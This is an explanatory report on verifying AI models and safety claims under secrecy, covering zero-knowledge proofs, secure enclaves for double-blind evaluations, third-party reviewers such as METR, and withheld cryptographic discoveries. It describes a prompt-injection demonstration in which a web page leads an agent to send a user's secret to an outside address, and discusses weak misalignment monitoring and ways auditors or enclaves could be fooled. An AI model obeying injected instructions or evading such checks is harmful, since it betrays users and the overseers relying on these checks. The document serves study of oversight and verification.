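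Attaching a proof to each of a hosted model's answers would show that they came from the model the auditor tested, provided that the auditor recorded the model's commitment during testing. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's computation one layer at a time, the verifier first compares the commitment with the model's announced identity.

But the provider has to serve the whole-number version of the model that the proof covers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard text. Solberg's versions of two newer models score within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Song objects that commercial providers don't run such versions, so customers learn little from a proof about one of them about the service they pay for.

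FlashProve-Next instead tests the provider's ordinary computation and allows for small rounding differences. This loosens the guarantee. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as sending requests to a cheaper model, would corrupt far more of the computation than that. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples, and the work of proving rises roughly in proportion.

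### Forklifts and elephants

A sound proof can still mislead a verifier who asked for the wrong thing. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who receives a proof that a hidden product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol. The buyer expects a forklift and gets an elephant, having never thought to ask how much water the product drinks. Someone who could look at the product would know which questions to ask. The paper uses this example to argue for enclaves, where a buyer's AI agent could examine the whole product, but the objection to relying on proofs holds even if enclaves aren't the answer.

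A proof that a model scored 90% on a test can mislead, because the owner may have trained the model on the test questions. An auditor using ZkAudit could ask for a proof that the questions are not in the committed training data, but the owner chose what to commit. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the provider picks or forges the dataset, and notes that earlier work on proofs of training does the same. The verifier therefore needs a reason outside the proof to believe that the data are what the owner says they are.

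### When the answer is the secret

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement being proved, and sometimes that statement is what a rival wants to know. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project. Announcing that it had achieved a controlled chain reaction, without explaining how, would have steered competing programmes away from dead ends. A company that proves its model can do something new helps its competitors in the same way. The weak country that feared being outbargained has this problem too.

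A prover can reveal less by proving a vaguer claim, for example that a score is above 80% rather than exactly 93%. The verifier may then ask for more proofs. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number out of 128, so a prover that keeps answering whether the score is above a given threshold soon reveals the score, even if each proof reveals nothing beyond its answer. Stephenson and colleagues consider releasing coarse information in stages, with a payment at each stage. They expect this to be very expensive and doubt that it could fully prevent leaks while also telling the buyer enough.

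Each proof can also leak a little information. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. A service issuing one proof per second would reach that number in just over five hours, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. The faster spot check in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes some of the model's weights in every proof. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can safely serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

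A customer can learn something about a provider's hidden computation even when the provider doesn't produce a proof. If the provider runs its ordinary model but proves a whole-number version, the two will sometimes disagree, most often when two possible next words are almost tied. An honest provider can't prove the ordinary model's answer in those cases. Song shows that if such failures happen at any steady rate, a customer who keeps asking questions will eventually learn something about what the provider is hiding. The provider therefore has to limit how many questions it answers or design the system so that honest failures almost never happen.

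### Proving that one holds an attack

Someone who finds a way to break a widely used system wants its users to take the danger seriously, but a full explanation would also help attackers. The usual compromise is to tell the people who can fix the flaw and publish the details later, which works badly when the fix takes years. A zero-knowledge proof can instead convince everyone that the attack exists while keeping the method secret.

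In March 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof in place of its design for a quantum attack, because it wanted users to switch to safer cryptography without giving attackers a blueprint. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits (its basic units) could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much else. That was nearly 20 times fewer qubits than earlier estimates, though no such computer exists yet. Earlier researchers had shown that such proofs were feasible, but mainly by applying them to flaws that were already public. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* invited other researchers and policymakers to discuss whether this kind of disclosure should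 become a norm.

The proof covers one step of the attack, which accounts for most of the computation. It shows that Google has a circuit with a certain fingerprint, no larger than a stated size, that gave the right result on 9,024 test inputs. Google wrote a program that tests circuits and proved that the program had accepted the secret circuit. The program derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing every test, or roughly 1 in 10³⁹.

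The estimate of half a million qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof does not cover. The wording of the claim revealed two facts about Google's approach, though Babbush and colleagues thought any expert would have guessed both. They also noted the irony that their proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

In April, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof like Google's without a quantum computer. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presented a proof that appeared to improve on Google's result in every respect, but its circuit was a fake that exploited bugs in Google's testing program. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had accepted the circuit, but the program should have rejected it. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were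 unaffected. Trail of Bits could find the problem because Google had published the testing program. A verifier of such a proof has to trust that program as well as the mathematics, so the prover can't keep the program secret.

The secret lasted about two months. At the start of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, published circuits that needed similar resources to Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by late July, more than a hundred people working with AI agents in an open contest had reduced a combined measure of size and running time to less than half of Google's figure, although differences in the task make the comparison inexact.

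Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, had not expected the secret to last the year. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) gives three reasons why this kind of proof is a poor way to keep a secret. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, as Stephenson and colleagues had argued. The proof also identifies who holds the secret, and therefore whom to threaten for it. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

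The case doesn't show how much the announcement helped. Gidney says that Google's own earlier papers contained the key ideas and that Schrottenloher put them together, so someone might have matched the result soon anyway. A flaw in an obscure program, with no published hints, could stay secret longer. But a useful warning has to identify the system at risk, which also shows attackers where to look. Defenders often need the technical details too. Trail of Bits argues that a proof can persuade people to act but can't replace eventual disclosure.

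## Running checks inside secure enclaves

A zero-knowledge proof protects the prover's secrets but not the verifier's. To prove that its model passed a safety test, a company has to run the model on the test questions, so the company sees the questions and could train its next model on them. The evaluator could keep its questions private by running the test itself, but it would then need the model's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights for this purpose. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements are especially bad at protecting evaluators' secrets.

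A secure enclave can protect both sides, because not even the computer's owner is supposed to be able to see inside it. The two parties send in their secrets, run a program both have approved, and take out only the result. The idea resembles the information barrier for warheads and has the same difficulty, which is that both sides have to trust the equipment.

### How a chip vouches for a program

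The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The host (whoever runs the machine) can copy the memory but gets only encrypted data.

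The chip uses its signing key for attestation, which is a signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. It takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as the layer loads, and signs the whole set. Before sending any data, each party makes three checks:

- The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The statement includes a random number that the party has just supplied, so it can't be an old one.
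- The fingerprints match those of the software the party has approved.

The statement also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each party uses that key to set up an encrypted channel, so its data goes to the attested program and not to another program on the same machine.

A fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which program it belongs to. Developers can publish the source code and build it in a way that always produces an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare fingerprints, and one honest person who finds a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. This doesn't work for the chip's lowest layers of software, because their makers keep the code secret.

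Attestation shows which program an enclave is running, but not whether that program is harmless. An enclave can run a program that copies everything to its author, so both parties have to read the code or trust someone who has.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Trask and colleagues set out a procedure for a model's owner, who is the prover, and an evaluator, who is the verifier:

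1. They agree to run a test, and one of them starts an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both request an attestation and check it.
3. The owner sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the questions and the marking code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
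5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they chose in advance. They then shut it down, which destroys the memory key.

The code under review may itself contain trade secrets, so the proposed solution lets each party black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. Hidden code could multiply tables of numbers, for example, but couldn't open a network connection. This lets the evaluator approve the code without reading all of it.

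The shutdown is also useful in bargaining. *Conditional Recall* proposes enclaves as a way for AI agents to forget what they learned if talks fail.

Both parties still depend on several others:

| Who they must trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | It keeps a copy of a chip's secret numbers, or leaves a flaw in its closed software |
| The holder of the certificate keys | It certifies something that isn't a genuine chip |
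| The host | It attacks the hardware in its possession, or colludes with the chip maker |
| Whoever reviewed the program | They miss a way for data to get out |
| Any outside service that checks attestations | It approves a false one |

### The first test with real secrets

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested its enclave software with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing confidential information.

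In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* announced the first test with real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on questions from a safety benchmark that no model had processed before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI marked the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The public evidence therefore covers the method but not the model's safety.

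Trask and colleagues report less than 5% extra computation, though that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the graphics processor they used. *Conditional Recall* cites up to 7% for the same generation of chips. The larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The pilot fell short of the full design in three ways. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI could neither inspect it nor restrict it to the approved list of functions. Outsiders could not rebuild an exact copy of the operating system. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, on a machine in Google's cloud.

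AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted it. That seems reasonable, because the main danger was that AVERI's questions would accidentally end up in Google's training data, and the usual alternative is to send them to the company in plain text. But if Google had been determined to read the questions, it could have tried several ways.

Demand for such tests is likely to grow. MINT Research notes that an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer and the data owner.

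### A score that follows the model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to tie a test result to the model that customers get. One enclave runs the audit and publishes an attestation linking the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test. A second enclave, which serves customers, loads a model only if its fingerprint matches that of the audited model. Each answer then comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it.

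They built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor, and tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, ordinary processor | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Most of the gap with normal service came from having no graphics processor, which made the system about 100 times slower. Compressing the model also reduced its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The Gemini pilot avoided much of this by using a graphics processor with its own enclave features, but its model fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many.

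### Rechecking a sample of the work

If a model is too big for an enclave, the provider can run it on ordinary hardware and use the enclave to recheck parts of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this to fine-tuning, where a client pays a company to train a secret model further on the client's data. The company divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. During training, it gives the client hash commitments to the numbers that pass between blocks. The client later picks some blocks, and an enclave at the company recomputes them. The client learns whether the results match but never sees the weights.

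The record-keeping made training 11% to 28% slower for a model with 14 billion parameters, and 18% to 36% slower for one with 8 billion. Rechecking a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. If the company tampered with 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the client checked ten at random, the client would have a 65% chance of catching it. If the company tampered with only one block, the chance would be 1%. The client can improve its odds by choosing which blocks to check. To catch poisoned training data, for example, it can check the block that takes in the data at every step.

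The enclave's processor rounds numbers slightly differently from the graphics processor, so the check has to allow small discrepancies. When Jin and colleagues checked a model's answers in a common low-precision number format, they had to allow discrepancies so large that cheating could go undetected. They needed a more precise format to get a useful guarantee.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, apply sampling to differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to skip it and tell regulators otherwise. In the paper's system, older graphics processors with no enclave features do the heavy calculations. An enclave on the main processor holds the model, adds the noise and recomputes a random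 sample of steps. It also keeps a running total of rounding discrepancies and stops training if the total gets too large.

For language models, this made private training take 4.4% to 14.9% longer than normal. Training entirely inside the enclave took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. Ge and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs of the same claim can add more than 1,000 times the work, even for a model with only 10 million parameters.

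A company that cheats on only a few training steps may escape detection. If, for example, the enclave checked one step in twenty, it would have about an 8% chance of missing all of 50 dishonest steps. Ge and colleagues tolerate about 50 such steps, which is less than 1% of the training in their language model tests. Cheating on 50 steps improved the model by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was 2.3 points, so a company that only wants a better model has little to gain. But a company that wanted to expose one person's data could do much more damage, because in their worst-case calculation the privacy loss could grow by a factor of hundreds.

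### What the program sends out

AI agents often have to search the web or use another company's service, and each request can carry private data out of the enclave. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that declares every message based on a user's data before sending it. A second enclave records the message's exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read. The provider can't secretly delete entries or show the user a different log, because the user checks both enclaves' attestations and the log's signature.

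Over 723 tasks, the declarations increased average time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or about 0.4%. In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction, and the agent sent the secret to an outside address without mentioning this in its reply. The system didn't prevent the leak, but the user could see in the log what the agent had sent and where.

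A provider could make its declarations useless by putting the data in a code that the user can't read. Shiina and colleagues assume it wouldn't, because others could examine the record later. That assumption is fair for a company that needs its customers' trust, but weaker for a hostile government.

The alternative is to restrict what can leave the enclave. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across a customer's conversations and reports to OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. Shiina and colleagues point out that repeated signals could still add up to a larger disclosure, much as repeated yes-or-no proofs can reveal an exact score.

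*Auditor in a box* takes the restriction further. It describes a prototype in which an AI model inside an enclave reads one party's private data and answers questions that both parties have approved, if necessary with a single yes or no per run. Such an auditor could handle questions that nobody knows how to write as equations, such as whether a set of conversations is mostly about work. But both parties know which model is used, and its weights are public, so the audited party could test text on a copy until it found some that misled the auditor. One proposed defence is to pick the model at random from several when the audit begins. The prototype runs from start to finish but doesn't yet keep its users' data secure.

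Like all these systems, it also cannot detect programs that run outside the enclave, because an attestation shows only that a program ran inside it. A company could send its approved training run through the enclave and carry out a forbidden one in another building. *Auditor in a box* suggests that human auditors with wide access should return periodically to look for such hidden runs.

### How well the protection has held

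Researchers have repeatedly broken enclave protections. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves in 2023, 2024 and 2025, including one in 2024 that extracted a model's weights. Attestation helps when the maker can fix a flaw with an update, because the signed statement includes the chip's software version and a verifier can refuse to deal with a chip running an old version.

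Several attacks in 2025 required physical access to the machine. In one of them, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed in October that an attacker with inexpensive equipment could obtain the keys that Intel's and AMD's newest enclaves use for attestation. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also defeats attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which rely on those enclaves. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the team forged a statement describing a meaningless program, and the statement passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

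Intel (2025) responded that its product is not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that an update to the chip's software couldn't repair Intel's memory encryption.

The makers' position makes sense for a cloud customer who worries about hackers and trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, but it doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the owner of the building. The Gemini pilot used Intel's and Nvidia's enclaves in Google's cloud, so AVERI relied on Google not to attempt such an attack.

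### When the prover owns the building

The damage from a broken enclave depends on who has the machine.

| Where the machine is | What a dishonest host could do |
|---|---|
| With the prover | Read the verifier's questions and fake the result |
| With the verifier | Copy the prover's model |
| With a third party | Any of these |

Two companies can choose a cloud provider they both trust, and can sue if someone cheats. A state is unlikely to let its most valuable models leave the country, so the machine running the enclave would probably stay with the prover. The verifier would then depend on an enclave held by a government with laboratories, plenty of time and complete control of the building. Chip makers say their products don't protect against the kind of physical attack such a government could carry out.

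Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so China would also have to believe that none of them had kept a copy of the secret numbers in their chips or could be made to hand one over. The United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. For warhead inspections, Kowitt and colleagues proposed that the host take apart most copies of an instrument to look for tampering. That helps less here, because examining a chip cannot show whether its maker kept a record of the numbers inside. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that two users who both trust Amazon may be happy to use its cloud, but that an arrangement between the United States and China would need far more care over the hardware.

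### Enclaves compared with proofs

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under 5% extra on a recent graphics processor, by Nvidia's figures | 41 to 93 times the ordinary computation, for Sable and FlashProve |
| Claims it can check | Anything a program can test, including broad questions put to an AI auditor | Claims that someone has turned into equations |
| Whose secrets it hides | Both parties' | The prover's |
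| What the parties must trust | The chip maker, the keys, the program and whoever has the machine | The mathematics and the program that defines the claim |
| What happens if it fails | The host can fake results and read the secrets inside | A false claim passes, or the proofs leak some of the secret |

Enclaves are the more practical choice when both sides have secrets, or when the model is large and the parties trust the same host. They can also test the model as the company runs it, whereas Sable and FlashProve need a whole-number version. Cryptographic methods can let two parties compute on each other's secrets without special hardware, but *Auditor in a box* notes that these can be prohibitively slow.

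Proofs are better suited than enclaves to a narrow claim between parties who trust nobody's hardware. The prover can keep its weights on its own machines, so a forged proof deceives the verifier without exposing the model. With an enclave, an attacker who steals one attestation key can both deceive a party and read the data that party sent in.

Parties who don't trust any single chip maker could run the same test on enclaves from several. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe. Suppose there are three makers, and each one's enclave independently has a 10% chance of being broken. A false result would have to come from all three enclaves, and the chance that all three are broken is 0.1%. But all three would hold the model and the questions, and the chance that at least one is broken and could leak them is 27%.

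## Intermediaries who see the secret and report only a verdict

Parties who don't trust a chip can give their secrets to a person or institution they both trust. A human intermediary can look at everything, follow up on surprises and report only a conclusion. Mechanism design, the study in economics of rules that produce a desired result among people with private information, gives some idea of how much even an ideal intermediary can achieve.

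### A sale that no procedure can guarantee

Suppose a seller owns a patent that is worth between $0 and $100 to her and between $0 and $100 to a buyer. Each knows only their own figure and thinks every figure in the range is equally likely for the other. A sale is worthwhile whenever the buyer's figure is higher. (An open textbook uses the same set-up in its chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*.)

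A buyer and a seller could tell an intermediary the most he would pay and the least she would accept, and let the intermediary set a price halfway between. But then the buyer would gain by understating his figure and the seller by overstating hers, so some worthwhile sales would fall through. To get true figures, the intermediary has to set terms that make honesty the best choice for each side.

If every worthwhile sale goes ahead, a buyer with a figure of $60 gets the patent 60% of the time. A buyer with a figure of $61 could claim $60, get the patent just as often, and make a dollar more than the $60 buyer each time. To keep him honest, the procedure must give him an average profit about 60 cents higher than the $60 buyer's. Adding up these differences from a figure of zero gives the $60 buyer a profit of at least $18, and a buyer with figure v at least v²/200. That minimum averages $16.67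 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller also needs an average of $16.67, but the sales create only $16.67 of value on average, half of what the two need together.

An outsider would have to pay the rest. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that if the two values are independent and it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile sale without a subsidy. This applies to haggling and sealed bids as much as to mediators. In the example, the best procedure completes only sales where the buyer's figure is at least $25 higher than the seller's. It loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the gains, because the lost sales are the least valuable.

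The result assumes that neither side can prove its figures. If both could prove them to an intermediary who was bound to set the halfway price, every worthwhile sale would go ahead. The result also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop that assumption and find that efficient trade is sometimes possible.

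A similar obstacle appears in the weak-point example if country 2 can't prove its strength. A procedure that never led to war would have to give country 2 the same average share whether it was weak or strong, because a weak country could copy whatever a strong one said. That share would have to be at least 0.6, leaving at most 0.4 for country 1. But country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak and expects 0.5 from war, so it would refuse to take part.

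### How a mediator can reduce the risk of war

A mediator may still make war less likely. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study a mediator who can recommend a settlement but can't enforce it. In their model, two countries divide something worth 1, and each privately knows whether it is strong or weak.

Suppose, for example, that each country is strong with probability 0.6. In a war between equals, each expects 0.4. In an unequal war, the strong country expects 0.7 and the weak one 0.1. Always proposing an equal split would fail, because a strong country expects 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.52 from war, more than the 0.5 it would get from the split.

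So the mediator first asks each country in private whether it is strong. The table compares the best result a go-between can achieve by passing on both answers with the best a mediator can achieve by keeping them confidential.

| The two countries | Go-between who passes on the answers | Mediator who keeps them confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | The strong one gets 0.7 | The strong one gets 0.7 two-thirds of the time and 0.5 otherwise |
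| Both strong | Equal split one time in six, otherwise war | Equal split four times in nine, otherwise war |
| Overall chance of war | 30% | 20% |

Two strong countries must sometimes fight because a weak country would otherwise always claim to be strong. The risk of war against a strong opponent deters the weak country from lying.

Confidentiality lets the mediator get the same honesty with less war. A strong country that knew its opponent was weak would reject anything below 0.7. But when the mediator recommends an equal split, the strong country can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Given the odds in the table, there is a two-thirds chance that the opponent is strong, so war is worth 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5. That is no more than the offer, so the strong country can accept. Weak countries now do better on average by telling the truth and gain less from bluffing, so the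 mediator can let more pairs of strong countries settle.

Hörner and colleagues show that such a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. In an earlier version of the paper, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2010) found that mediation does better than open talks when conflict is intense or uncertainty is large. With the numbers above, lowering the chance that a side is strong to 0.5 makes the chance of war 25% with either mediation or open talks.

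The mediator must also sometimes let talks between two strong countries collapse, even when it knows both would accept an equal split. A mediator who cared only about peace would be tempted to keep them talking, and once countries expected that, weak ones would start to bluff. Nobody can tell from a single dispute whether a mediator has followed the right odds. A program in a secure enclave could stick to them, if both sides trusted the enclave.

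The model ends when the countries settle, so it leaves out how they might later use what they learned. A strong country that receives 0.7 knows that its opponent is weak. If it could use that knowledge for a sneak attack, the mediator would have caused the kind of harm that kept country 2 from admitting inspectors.

### When the intermediary has something to gain

An intermediary that knows both sides' secrets may use them for its own ends. Some reports accused the United States of doing this with what it overheard through the UN's inspections in Iraq. In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li studied a commercial version of this problem by asking which auctions remain honest if the auctioneer can break the rules whenever no bidder would notice.

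In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders can safely name the most they would pay. If the bids are $100 and $60, the winner should pay $60. But the auctioneer has seen both bids and can claim that the other one was $99, and the winner can't tell. If winners pay their own bids, this lie is useless, but bidders then have reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. In an open auction with rising bids and a well-chosen minimum price, the auctioneer has little to gain from inventing bids because he doesn't know how high the real bidder will go. An intermediary is easier to trust if it learns too little to profit from cheating, or if the person it would cheat could detect the lie.

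Another possibility is to make the rule-maker prove that it followed the rules. Economists usually assume that it announces the rules publicly, but this may reveal its own secrets, such as a seller's costs. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, use zero-knowledge proofs to let the rule-maker commit to hidden rules and prove, without a mediator, that they give participants the right incentives and that the outcome follows from them.

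In a simple case, a seller commits to a secret price using a hash, and the buyer then names the most he would pay. If that is at least the secret price, she reveals the price and he pays it. Otherwise, she proves only that her price was higher. The buyer can safely name his true limit because the seller can no longer change the price. But she learns that limit and could use it the next time they bargain.

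### An evaluator inside an AI company

AI companies have begun to use intermediaries to vouch for their safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company explained that it could not publish all the information relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR would see that information and publish its conclusions.

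Five days later, METR published a review carried out under an older and narrower arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic had published a redacted version of its risk report, and METR read the internal version.

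METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outsiders could compare METR's reasoning with the public report, but they had to trust METR's account of the withheld examples. METR relied entirely on the internal report, so it could not have noticed anything Anthropic left out of both versions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR did roughly what an intermediary is meant to do by telling readers that the monitoring had weaknesses without telling them how to evade it.

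In November, the public saw much less of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

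The same assessment shows how much a short verdict can leave out. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and included a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than double" would be equally accurate for a speed-up of 1.97 or 1.2.

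A pass-or-fail verdict works well for warheads if real ones and fakes give very different readings. It is much less informative when the true value may be close to the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

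Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to do this job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify it. The October review is some evidence that METR will publish criticism and that Anthropic will let it. But Anthropic had little reason to veto a review that agreed with its main conclusion, so the case doesn't show what would happen if METR found the risk unacceptable.

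*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises an objection that more independence would not answer. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An inspector with a radiation detector can state how often the detector misses a fake, but METR has to exercise judgment. When the evidence is secret, other experts can't check whether they would have judged it the same way.

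### One discovery published and another withheld

Late in 2026, AI companies announced two sets of results about the security of cryptography within a week, and handled them in opposite ways.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One of its unreleased models had found the results, which came with computer-checkable proofs and included a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep adopting the standards.

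Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told journalists that there had been a discovery and that it was "new" and "valid", Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) confirmed that the NSA had been referring to weaknesses the companies had found separately while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

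| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could check | The papers and the proofs | Whether the companies' and governments' accounts agreed |
| What they took on trust | The panel's forecast and, for non-experts, its judgment of the standards | That the weaknesses exist, how serious they are and which systems they spare |
| What the announcement gave away | The whole attack | That the flaws are mathematical, that they affect current algorithms but not the new standards, and that AI models can find them |

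Publishing the lattice attack carried little immediate danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has built yet. Publishing an attack on cryptography in current use could expose systems before their owners had time to replace the vulnerable cryptography.

The British confirmation is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the public can't tell whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves or relied on American assurances. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

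The companies' changes to their own plans are better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously. Both had intended to move their systems to the new standards over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A company that thought the problem trivial would be unlikely to speed up that work, although the decision doesn't reveal what the problem is.

The companies offered no technical evidence to support their statements. A hash commitment to the findings would at least have let them prove later what they had known on 5 December. A zero-knowledge proof like the one Google used for its quantum attack could have shown more, but the companies would have had to identify the cryptography under attack in the claim they were proving.

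The announcement narrowed the search even without giving a name. Each reassurance about what was safe removed some candidates, and the two companies' separate successes suggested that others could succeed too. Gidney had already warned, after Google's disclosure, that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find.

Saying so little also created an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*. Some feared that widely used encryption was completely broken and that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Unlike Grossman's seller, the companies had reason to keep quiet however serious the flaw was, so people could infer little about its severity from their silence.

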